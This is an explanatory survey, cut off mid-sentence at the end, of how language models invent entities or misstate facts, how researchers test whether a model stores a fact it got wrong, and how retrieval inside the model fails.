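# Invented entities and misremembered facts in language models

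## Kinds of factual error in language models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, such as who wrote a paper, when a treaty took effect, or which court decided a case. Some of the answers are false, and readers are unlikely to notice from the prose because the false answers are as fluent and assured as the true ones.

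Researchers usually call a factual error by a language model a "hallucination", but the term is too broad. A chatbot may invent a court case, or it may give the wrong year for a real one, and both errors get the same name. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five leading conferences that had the word "hallucination" in the paper's title. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and most reported a single rate for all types of error.

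An older sense of "hallucination", still in use, concerns faithfulness. It refers to text that departs from a document the user supplied, such as a summary that reverses what an article reported. Factual errors are departures from facts about the world. A reader can check a summary against the article, but checking a factual claim requires searching for the person, paper or court record it mentions, which sometimes doesn't exist.

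### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the text so far. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The weights contain nothing like an encyclopedia entry that a person could read.

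During pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it better predicts each next token. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in that text is labeled true or false. A model can learn the rules of spelling from the text, but no such rules determine a person's birthday. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pretrained model completing the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The model produces a date because the sentence calls for one, even though that birthday never appeared in the training text.

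Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. The assistant still generates text by prediction. In *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) stress that this same process produces accurate and made-up citations with equal confidence. Pretraining text also stops at some date, the knowledge cutoff, but a model can still produce plausible sentences about later events.

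So far this describes a model answering from memory, using only its weights. Most assistants can now also search the web or read documents and use that text to answer. The two abilities differ enough that *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, scores them separately. Sharpton and colleagues note that a model can still find the right source and misread it. A wrong date copied from a bad web page is poor evidence about the weights, so studies of what a model has learned usually turn the search tool off.

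Many models can also "think" before answering by generating intermediate text. A model that thinks may reach the right answer by inference or educated guessing from other facts, which makes it harder to test whether it has the fact itself in its weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) therefore turn thinking off for this test.

A model may also abstain by replying that it does not know or that the thing in question may not exist. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and answered 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and answered 26% incorrectly. The two models answered nearly the same share correctly, 24% and 22%, so anyone who counts an abstention as a failure will rate them about equal. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had written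 papers on hallucination. Of these, 23 thought that researchers should keep expressed uncertainty separate from hallucination, and four said that their own work had done so.

Errors are concentrated in the long tail, the many facts and entities that appear rarely in training text. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears so often in the training text, but they more often get the title of a working scientist's dissertation wrong. Some researchers look for the origin of these errors inside the model. They train probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity. Steering means changing that activity while the model runs in order to change its output.

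### Existence and storage

Anyone who wants to know what kind of factual error a model has made has to settle two separate matters.

One way to classify factual errors in language models is by whether the thing described exists. A fabrication is an invented entity or event presented as real, where an entity is a particular thing with a name, such as a person, a paper, a court case or a company. A distortion is an error about something real, such as a wrong date, place or author. A conflation is a distortion that attributes to one entity facts that are true of another.

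The other distinction is whether the model stores the correct fact in its weights. Calderon and colleagues call the alternatives "empty shelves" (the fact is not stored) and "lost keys" (the fact is stored but not retrieved). A fact counts as stored, or "encoded" in many papers, if the model can reproduce it under at least one favourable prompt, even if it answers other prompts wrongly. A wrong answer is an error from ignorance if the model does not store the fact, and an error despite knowledge if it does. A recall failure is a failure to produce a stored fact in reply to an ordinary question. *HACK* (2025) also divides hallucinations by whether the model stores the fact, and adds a second axis for the model's certainty.

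The evidence suggests that language models make more errors about facts they have learned than about facts they never learned, at least for facts that Wikipedia contains. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts in their test but could not reliably answer questions about many of them.

A librarian can establish that a cited paper was never written without using the model that cited it, because a paper's existence is a fact about the world. Whether the model has stored a fact is a property of the model, so checking it requires asking the model the question in other ways.

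### Five false sentences about Marie Curie

Suppose that a model, in the course of a short life of the physicist and chemist Marie Curie, produces these five sentences, all of them false:

- She supervised the doctorate of Odile Brancourt, a chemist from Lille.
- The Paris police arrested her in 1912.
- She discovered X-rays.
- She won her Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913.
- She won a further Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1935.

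Curie did have doctoral students, including Marguerite Perey, but Odile Brancourt never existed. The sentence is therefore a plain case of fabrication, not a garbled account of a real person's career.

The arrest is also a fabrication, though a less obvious one, because Curie and the Paris police both existed.

The sentence about X-rays is a conflation because it credits Marie Curie with a real discovery made by another scientist. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen*. The error may come from Curie's work organising mobile X-ray teams during the First World War, which is described in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Marie Curie*, but the sentence alone is not enough to establish the cause.

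Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, so a model that gives the year as 1913 has made a simple distortion. An answer of 1903 would be harder to classify, because she won her physics prize that year and the model probably attached the date of one prize to the other.

A model that says Marie Curie won the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry is conflating her with her daughter, Irène Joliot-Curie. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1935* lists Joliot-Curie and her husband, Frédéric Joliot, as joint winners for the synthesis of new radioactive elements. The two women worked in the same field, both won the chemistry prize, and shared part of a surname. A reader who knows that Marie Curie died in July 1934 can catch the error. A model may well store the date of her death and still make the error, because storing two facts does not guarantee that it will check one against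 the other.

None of the five sentences shows whether the model stores the correct information. Because people have written about Curie so often, any large model may well store the year 1911, which would make the wrong date an error despite knowledge. But that is an inference from her fame, and checking it would require asking the model again.

Nor can one work out storage from existence. All four combinations can occur:

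| | The model stores the truth | The model does not store the truth |
|---|---|---|
| **The thing asserted does not exist** | It cites an invented paper for a result, and names the real paper when the user rephrases the request | It makes up a title for a dissertation whose real title it never learned |
| **The thing asserted exists** | It gives the 1935 prize to Marie Curie, and names Irène when the user asks who won that year | It guesses the date of a real event whose date it never learned |

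A model can invent a paper even when the real one is stored in its weights, as in the top left cell. A fact counts as stored if the model produces it under at least one prompt, but other prompts may fail to elicit it. When a request for a reference fails to elicit the real one, the model will write something in the form of a reference unless it abstains.

Real cases are harder to classify than made-up examples. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three wrong dates. The birthdays belong in the bottom row, since Kalai has a birthday, which the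 model misstated. The dissertations belong in the top row, because readers find a work by its title and each of these titles names a dissertation that Kalai did not write. This second case is less clear, since Kalai did write a dissertation and the answers could also be classed as errors about its title.

The model's answers about the column varied, which suggests that it was guessing and didn't know the right one. But three tries at one wording can't confirm this, because a model can guess under one phrasing and answer correctly under another.

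### How the HAD taxonomy divides factual errors

Several published classifications separate invented things from wrong statements about real ones. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists "incorrect facts" and "fabricated entities/information" separately. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes text that contradicts established knowledge from text that looks factual but cannot be verified with any known evidence. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the most detailed scheme, in *HAD*, to train models that detect hallucinations. It has eleven categories, seven for faithfulness and four for factuality.

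Xu and colleagues divide the four categories of factual error into two groups, based on whether established knowledge can directly refute the claim. The first group, fact contradiction, covers claims that can be directly refuted. It includes factual recall errors, which get a single "atomic" fact wrong, and factual inference errors, in which the text leaves several facts incomplete or mixes them up, for example by confusing periods, people or events. The second group, fact fabrication, covers claims that can't be directly refuted. It includes fabricated entities, which are new names, objects or concepts with no basis in reality, and fictional attributions, which make something up about a real entity.

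The table gives their example of each category and the scores of their detector with 14 billion weights, both alone and with a retrieved Wikipedia passage. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the errors in a category and raises fewer false alarms.

| Category | Example of the error | F1 alone | F1 with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | Lionel Messi now plays for Barcelona | 35.9 | 37.8 |
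| Factual inference error | Older cartoons have lighter moving objects because of the way computers coloured them | 26.9 | 52.2 |
| Fabricated entity | An underwater crystal network, the "Sapphire Lattice", turns tropical seas turquoise | 81.5 | 98.0 |
| Fictional attribution | Tsar Nicholas II negotiated secretly with Britain over a new monarchy in Eastern Europe | 70.5 | 87.9 |

The detector was far better at catching invention than garbling. Working alone, it often passed recall and inference errors as correct text. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to small models' limited background knowledge. The figures should be treated with caution because each category had only 54 to 74 test cases and the errors were artificial. GPT-4o created them by altering correct answers, and the researchers then checked and edited them. The detector had also been trained on errors made by the same procedure.

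That procedure also exposes a problem with the term "factual recall error", which is defined as an error caused by a model's inability to recall or access the relevant knowledge. GPT-4o did not fail to recall anything when it followed an instruction to introduce an error into a correct answer, and the people who sorted the examples saw only text. The Messi example has the same problem. Messi left Barcelona in 2021, so a model whose training text ended before then would be recalling that text correctly. The category groups errors by their visible form, a single wrong fact, although its name suggests a cause.

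The line between recall and inference errors is not sharp either. Crediting Curie with discovering X-rays is an inference error under the definition, because it confuses two individuals, but a recall error under the sorting rules, because it gets a single relationship wrong. The detector often mistook one category for the other. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each test example fitted its category and met the rules, and they agreed about 81% of the time.

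### An invented event in a real life

The sentence about Marie Curie's invented arrest is the hardest of the five to classify. It could arguably be called a distortion, much like a false date, because it makes a false claim about a real person. A reader can still look Curie up, which isn't possible with an invented student.

Inventing an event is fabrication, even if every name in the sentence is real, because events are particular things just as people are. Misdating a real event is a different error. If a model gives 1913 as the year of a Nobel Prize that was awarded in another year, correcting the year fixes the sentence. But changing the year, city or charge can't fix a claim about an arrest that never happened.

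Xu and colleagues' sorting rules imply the same conclusion. A recall or inference error may not introduce newly fabricated "entities or events", whereas fictional attribution excludes only new entities. An invented event in the life of a real person, such as the secret negotiations of Nicholas II, is therefore classed as fictional attribution, which is a form of fabrication.

Their reason for putting it there is less satisfactory. They define fictional attributions as claims that reliable sources can neither directly confirm nor disprove, yet their sorting rules allow that careful analysis and reasoning can refute them. Both can be right, depending on how well documented the person's life is. Biographers have studied Curie's life so closely that their silence about an arrest in 1912 is good evidence that none took place, but the same silence about a provincial chemist of the period would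 prove very little. If refutability is the criterion, the same invention changes category depending on how famous the person is. Existence is a steadier criterion, because the police either arrested the chemist or did not, even if nobody can now find out which.

Classifying errors by whether the thing described exists also has a practical weakness. Before calling the arrest a fabrication, a checker has to rule out that it happened to somebody else. If the Paris police arrested another scientist in 1912 and the model moved the episode to Curie, the sentence is a conflation, like the X-ray example. A checker who finds the original event can confidently call the error a conflation, but a failed search doesn't prove that there was no such event. The label "fabrication" is therefore always somewhat provisional for events, more so than for a paper, which would have to appear in a journal's table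 of contents.

The idea of storing the truth is also harder to apply to the invented arrest. For the misdated prize, the model could store the correct year, 1911. For the arrest, there is hardly any truth to store, because few people write down that Marie Curie was not arrested in 1912. Whether a true answer exists depends on what the user asked. If the user asked where she was that year, there is a true answer, which the model may or may not store. If the user asked why the police arrested her, no true answer can give a reason, and the model would have done better to reject the premise or abstain.

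## Testing whether a model stores the fact it got wrong

Suppose a model gives 1913 as the year of Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The correct year, 1911, may never have appeared in the model's training text, or it may have appeared but left no usable trace in the weights. Or the model may store the year in its weights but not produce it when asked an ordinary question. Researchers test for these failures by searching the training text, trying to elicit the fact under favourable conditions, or simply asking the model.

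### Searching the training text

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models and traced some of the errors back to large collections of training text. They sort errors by what the search turns up:

- **Type A:** the text contained the correct fact.
- **Type B:** the text contained the incorrect fact, or contained it in a setting that gave it another meaning.
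- **Type C:** the text contained neither, and the model over-generalised.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. For example, training data might give Barack Obama's birthplace correctly in news articles and wrongly on conspiracy websites.

The mix of error types depended on the task. One task was to determine whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, so a model that answered yes and named someone attributed the wrong college to a real senator. For the Llama models, the text commonly contained the senator's actual college, which makes these errors Type A.

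Invented software packages were often Type B. Python programs import packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, and models sometimes write code that imports a package the public index does not list. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of these invented names occurred in the training text. They included the names of files in a programmer's own project, packages no longer in use, and functions inside a package with a different name.

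The researchers also asked for accounts of a "famous meeting" between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. When a model wrote one, the two names had rarely appeared together in a training document. Type B errors were therefore rare in this task, and the stories had no visible source.

The package result shows that an invented entity can have a real origin. A package that nobody published is a fabrication in the ordinary sense, but the model may have copied its name from real code. Ravichander and colleagues use "fabrication" only for Type C errors, so their term describes where an error came from and doesn't indicate whether the thing exists.

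These figures are rough. Of the models in the package study, only OLMo has public training data, so for the Llama and GPT models the researchers searched public collections that may resemble the real data. The 72% is 21 of 29 names, and some of the invented names were placeholders such as "my_class" and "your_module", which probably appear in any large body of code. A match also does not prove that the matching text caused the error, and the researchers call for causal studies to settle that.

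A model can train on a senator's biography and retain nothing about the college the senator attended, so a Type A error may still come from ignorance. Determining what the weights store requires testing the model.

### Asking the same question six times

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, built a procedure for this and ran it on three openly released models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It has three steps:

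1. The model answers a trivia question six times, each time after seeing three worked examples. For one answer it takes the most probable token at every step, and for the other five it samples with a little randomness.
2. If none of the six answers is correct, the researchers label the question as one the model cannot answer, and its errors there as errors from ignorance. If all six are correct, they credit the model with the knowledge. They set aside everything in between.
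3. They put the questions with six correct answers to the model again, under a different introduction. A wrong answer now counts as an error despite knowledge.

On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, the models gave six correct answers to about two thirds of the questions and none to about 30%. On Natural Questions, another standard set, the shares were roughly a third and over 60%. The questions in between never made up more than 6% of either set.

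The introductions in the third step don't change the question. One kind asks for accuracy. Llama had answered that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt opened with a request for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Another kind puts the request in the voice of a particular character. A third tells a story, with spelling mistakes, about two students who only need to pass a test. With these introductions, the models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had just answered correctly six times. *HACK* also used introductions modelled on everyday requests, which human raters judged neutral, and with these the models got 4% to 11% wrong.

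A much more misleading setting put three worked examples before the question, each with a false answer, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. This raised the rate to between 11% and 24%.

The introduction may not explain all of these errors. In the mild settings, the second prompt also contained one worked example instead of three, and that change alone might have caused some of them. In either case, a model that can answer a question correctly may get it wrong after the prompt changes in a way that has no bearing on the question.

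Six correct answers are fairly good evidence that the model stores the fact, though it can repeat a lucky guess when the sampling adds so little randomness. Six wrong answers are weaker evidence that the model doesn't store it, because all six came from the same kind of prompt.

*Inside-Out* (2025), by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, illustrates that second worry. It defines "hidden knowledge" as factual knowledge that a model encodes in its weights but does not express in its outputs. The study measured knowledge both from models' internal activity and from their outputs, and found that the internal measure was consistently higher, by varying amounts. In the extreme case, the internal measure showed perfect knowledge of an answer that the model was very unlikely to produce even once in repeated sampling. The six-answer procedure would label such a case as ignorance.

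### Checking the labels with probes and steering

If the labels describe two real kinds of error, the model's internal activity might differ between them. Simhi and colleagues trained a probe to use the model's activity at the last token of each answer to classify it as correct, an error despite knowledge or an error from ignorance. They used up to 1,000 examples of each class and kept 30% of them for testing.

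The probe was right about 50% of the time in the mild settings and 60% to 70% of the time after false worked examples. Guessing would give 33%. The activity therefore carries some information about the kind of error, but the probe is wrong too often to diagnose a particular answer.

*HACK* used steering as a separate check. The researchers averaged the model's activity over wrong answers, averaged it over correct ones, and took the difference as a direction. As the model processed new questions, they pushed its activity that way:

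E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the model's activity on the current question, F is the average activity for correct answers, H is the average for wrong answers, and α is the strength of the push. They applied the push to the 48 attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They computed separate directions for the two kinds of error.

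Steering supplies no outside information, so it should correct an answer only when the model already stores the right one. Steering reduced errors despite knowledge by up to 22% and errors from ignorance by less than 8%. On TriviaQA, the difference held for all three models under every introduction. For example, with the everyday introductions, steering corrected 21% of Gemma's errors despite knowledge and 5% of its errors from ignorance.

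In the 2024 study, a simple instruction to be factual and precise produced a similar contrast. It corrected between 9% and 51% of errors about facts the model had stored, depending on the model and setting, but never much more than 3% of errors about facts it hadn't stored.

An error despite knowledge is, by definition, a departure from an answer the model normally gives. Almost any disturbance might restore that answer, including a new instruction, which is just another rewording. The checks therefore confirm that the correct answer was within easy reach in one group and out of reach in the other, but they do not show that the model lacks the facts in the second group. Steering also left about four fifths of the errors despite knowledge in place, so a failure to correct one answer does not show whether the model stores the fact.

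The labels are also specific to one model. *HACK* found that the models shared most of their knowledge, with an overlap of roughly 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions. But among the questions that two models could both answer, only 9% to 16% of their errors despite knowledge coincided, so a list of Llama's errors does not predict Gemma's well. Even within one model, different introductions produced different errors, with an overlap of 29% to 47%. Yet a probe trained to separate errors despite knowledge from correct answers under one introduction lost less than five percentage points under another, which suggests that the errors have something in common inside the model.

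### Confident errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for cases where a model stores the right answer but gives a wrong one with certainty. *HACK* sorts errors by whether the model stores the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one, which gives four kinds of error.

The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways, none of which depends on how confident its prose sounds. The simplest is the probability of the answer's first token. The second is the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one. The third, semantic entropy, comes from sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. If the answers have many different meanings, the model is uncertain.

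Each measure needs a cut-off between certain and uncertain answers. The researchers chose the value that best separated correct answers from errors, counting certain errors and uncertain correct answers as misclassified. They used equal numbers of correct answers and errors because the natural mix, in which errors are rare, gave a lower cut-off that would have made confident errors look more common.

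Even so, 9% to 43% of the errors the model made on questions it could answer were above the cut-off. If the error rates given earlier hold, confident errors would make up only a few percent of the questions the model could answer. The share of errors above the cut-off also depends heavily on the measure. For Mistral on Natural Questions, it was about 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy.

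The same errors passed the confidence cut-off under different introductions more often than they would have by chance. On Natural Questions, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 13% to 41%, depending on the model and the measure, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4% to 14%.

Mistral still made high-confidence errors after it was trained to follow instructions. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, and about a fifth of the instruction-trained model's errors had one of 0.9 or more.

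All these results come from small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights. The one larger model in the certainty studies, Gemma 2 with 27 billion, was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion version. This is too little evidence to estimate how often a much larger model makes such errors. The method is also awkward to apply to commercial models, because probes and steering require access to their internal activity.

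### Facts stored and facts known in WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues designed a test that needs only a model's answers, so they could also run it on commercial models. They tested 13 models on their benchmark, WikiProfile, which contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. A language model with access to web search wrote and filtered the questions, and the researchers checked the doubtful ones by hand.

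One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether a model stores this, the researchers give it the Wikipedia passage up to just before Paterson's name, then either let it continue the text or add a question about the bassist. Both tasks imitate the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data.

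To test whether an ordinary question works, they drop the passage. The direct question is which bassist formed the band, and the reverse question is which band Paterson formed. Each has two wordings, and all four versions also come in multiple-choice form.

The model answers each question eight times. A question's grade, g(q), is the share of correct answers among those that a grading model marks as correct or incorrect:

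g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Let E<sub>f</sub> be the two tasks with a lead-in for a fact f, and let Q<sub>f</sub> be the four ordinary questions about f.

- A model **encodes** f if g(q) > 0.5 for some q in E<sub>f</sub>.
- A model **knows** f if g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q<sub>f</sub>.

The researchers always turn thinking off when they test encoding. They test knowledge both with and without thinking, which yields five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for two of the strongest models in the study and for the largest and smallest versions of Gemma 3, an openly released model family.

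| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Calderon and colleagues use "recall failure" only for the third row, where the model answers wrongly even with thinking. In a wider sense, a model already fails to recall a fact when it answers wrongly without thinking, so the second row counts too. The two rows together make up 26% of the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5, although these models encode 95% to 98% of all the facts.

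In the Gemma columns, the larger model encodes far more facts than the smaller one, and a larger share of its errors concerns facts that it encodes. Small models still commonly get a fact wrong because they don't encode it.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare ones without thinking, against 84.6% of the popular ones. These results suggest that large models store many rare facts, although earlier studies often attributed errors on such facts to a lack of storage capacity.

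The direction of the question also affected recall. GPT-5 knew 82.9% of the facts it encoded when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. Some researchers have explained this "reversal curse" by supposing that a model learns the link between two names in only one direction. But the models could pick out answers that they failed to produce. In the multiple-choice version, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine of them.

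Wording, in contrast, made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This result is compatible with the errors that Simhi and colleagues induced, because a test that compares overall success rates does not detect individual answers that change in opposite directions. Simhi and colleagues also changed the text around the question, whereas WikiProfile changed the wording of the question itself.

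Thinking serves as a check on the labels, much as steering does in *HACK*. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of those that they did not encode. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. The researchers think retrieval is the simpler explanation for these results, since none of the questions requires more than one step. A model might instead be using the extra text to work out an answer from other facts, which would also be harder for a model that lacks those facts.

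### Whether the definitions are fair

The lead-in used to test whether a model has encoded a fact is about 100 words long, which may give the model enough context to guess the answer. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues keep the answer out of the lead-in, and their instructions rule out any fact that a reader could predict from it. For example, they would not accept "South Africa" after a sentence placing an airline in Johannesburg.

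The results for the smallest model partly support them. Gemma 3 1B got the same lead-ins and encoded only 14% of the facts, so the text alone does not reveal most answers. But a large model has far more background knowledge to guess from. A stricter check would use similar lead-ins about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which the model could only get right by guessing.

A model that completes a passage also may not have stored the fact in it, since it might reproduce a familiar sentence as a string of words without being able to use what it says. Calderon and colleagues accept memorisation as sufficient evidence of encoding, and they reserve "knows" for a model that can use the fact. Thinking recovers so many of these facts that most are probably stored as more than strings of words. Calderon and colleagues also suggest that a model may be able to state the hidden knowledge described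 in *Inside-Out*, which seems to be visible only in its internal activity, once the prompt resembles the training text.

The choice of Wikipedia also limits the result. The researchers chose it because developers are likely to give it priority in training, so they could measure encoding even in small models. They concede that their findings may not apply to other sources. The figure of 95% to 98% comes from the opening paragraphs of encyclopedia articles, so it is weak evidence about whether models encode a working scientist's birthday or the holding of a minor court case. Many invented answers concern facts like these.

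A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question, with or without a lead-in, and the questions are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of them. The 33-point gap would come entirely from the difference in scoring rules. With ten questions instead of four, the share of facts known would fall to 35%.

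The same arithmetic affects the comparison of rare and popular facts. If the chance of passing a question fell from 93% to 77%, the share of encoded facts would fall only from 99.5% to about 95%, while the share of known facts would fall from 75% to 35%. The definitions therefore partly explain why the gap between rare and popular facts is small in encoding and large in recall. This effect is smaller in practice than these figures suggest, though still present, because real questions about the same fact tend to succeed or fail together.

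Calderon and colleagues reply that the contrast is intentional, because one success is enough to show that a model stores a fact, but a model that really knows the fact should be able to answer whatever the wording or direction of the question. They also repeated the analysis with stricter pass marks, up to 0.99 for each question, and the strongest models still encoded nearly everything. This addresses the concern about the pass mark, but not the concern that a fact counts as stored if the model passes some question and as known only if it passes every question.

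The finding on reverse questions does not depend on the contrast, because the same rule applies to both directions. But the rule does affect how many failures are counted. About 35% of the facts GPT-5 encoded counted as not known when it had to pass all four questions, but only 17% did when it had to pass just the two direct ones. The recall failures are real on either count, since the model produces the fact under one prompt and usually fails to under another. But the 26% to 34% figure includes every fact for which the model failed at least one of four questions, so a person who asks a single question will meet such failures less often.

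## How a stored fact comes out wrong

A model that stores a fact still has to retrieve it, and retrieval takes many layers of computation. Researchers have traced how retrieval works using simple prompts that give a subject and a relation and leave the answer as the next word, such as "Beats Music is owned by". The model should continue this prompt with "Apple".

### From the subject's name to the answer

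A model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in every layer. If x<sub>ℓ</sub> is a token's vector after layer ℓ, then

x<sub>ℓ</sub> = x<sub>ℓ−1</sub> + a<sub>ℓ</sub> + m<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here a<sub>ℓ</sub> comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and m<sub>ℓ</sub> comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. In the example the final token is "by", so the information that leads to "Apple" has to get from the company's name to "by".

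Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how this happens in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and found three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** The early layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last token of its name.
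2. **Relation.** Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final token.
3. **Extraction.** In later layers, attention heads at the final token draw the attribute that fits the relation out of the subject's vector.

The researchers converted vectors from partway through the model into words, as the model does after its last layer, to see what they contained. GPT-J's vector for Joe Montana, an American football player, gave words such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 top-scoring tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of early feed-forward networks in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

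They tested the other two steps by blocking the final token's attention to particular words at particular layers. Blocking the words for the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject's name lowered it by up to 60%, with the effect appearing in later layers. For 68% of the prompts, the top word in the attention output of at least one GPT-2 layer was already the final answer. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens, so the attention heads were selecting it from many candidates.

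### Where recall breaks down

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, but Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to wrong ones in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts to three models with 6 to 7 billion weights. For each error, they checked whether the right answer had ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer's feed-forward output at the subject's name. They attributed the error to enrichment if it had not, and to extraction if it had, because the model had then retrieved the right answer but failed to select it.

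| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts completed correctly | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from failed enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from failed extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The researchers then added random noise to the subject's name and kept the runs in which the noise made the model prefer the right answer. They swapped the outputs of single components between runs to see which ones mattered. Early feed-forward networks contributed most to the enrichment errors, and late attention to the extraction errors. The wrong answer persisted in 45% of the noise trials for extraction errors, compared with 86% for enrichment errors. One would expect this difference if, in extraction errors, the right answer is already present and a small change is enough to produce it.

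Failed enrichment corresponds only loosely to ignorance, and failed extraction only loosely to an error despite knowledge. The top 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and "France" might rank that high for almost any subject with a French-sounding name, whether or not the model knows the fact. Conversely, the vector at a name also depends on the words before it, so a prompt with a fuller lead-in may retrieve an attribute that a bare question does not. WikiProfile's lead-ins may work partly this way.

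Newer work also finds that right and wrong answers diverge late. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a set of 131,072. They measured how far each example lay from the average of the correct ones. Correct and incorrect examples were about equally far away in the early layers, drew apart in the middle layers and differed most in the late ones. A small number of features accounted for most of the gap. This fits a failure of extraction but isn't strong evidence for one, because vectors in late layers are close to being turned into words and would differ between a right and a wrong answer wherever the error began.

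### How a common pairing displaces a rarer one

A subject's vector holds many attributes that compete during extraction, and only one of them is the answer. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each subject was associated with the right and wrong answers, using the vectors the model starts its computation from. In extraction errors, the wrong answer had the stronger association (1.69 versus 1.17).

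Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named one form of this competition "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It occurs when one part of a prompt is so strongly linked to a common answer that the model ignores the part that calls for a different one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. When asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", a paper by Yi Tay and others, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. The researchers attribute this to "scaling laws" overshadowing the rest of the title.

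To measure the effect, they consider two kinds of statement that share some text X. The common kind adds a detail a and has the answer Y<sub>a</sub>, while the rare kind adds a detail b and has the answer Y<sub>b</sub>. Overshadowing means answering Y<sub>a</sub> to a prompt that contains b. The relative error rate is

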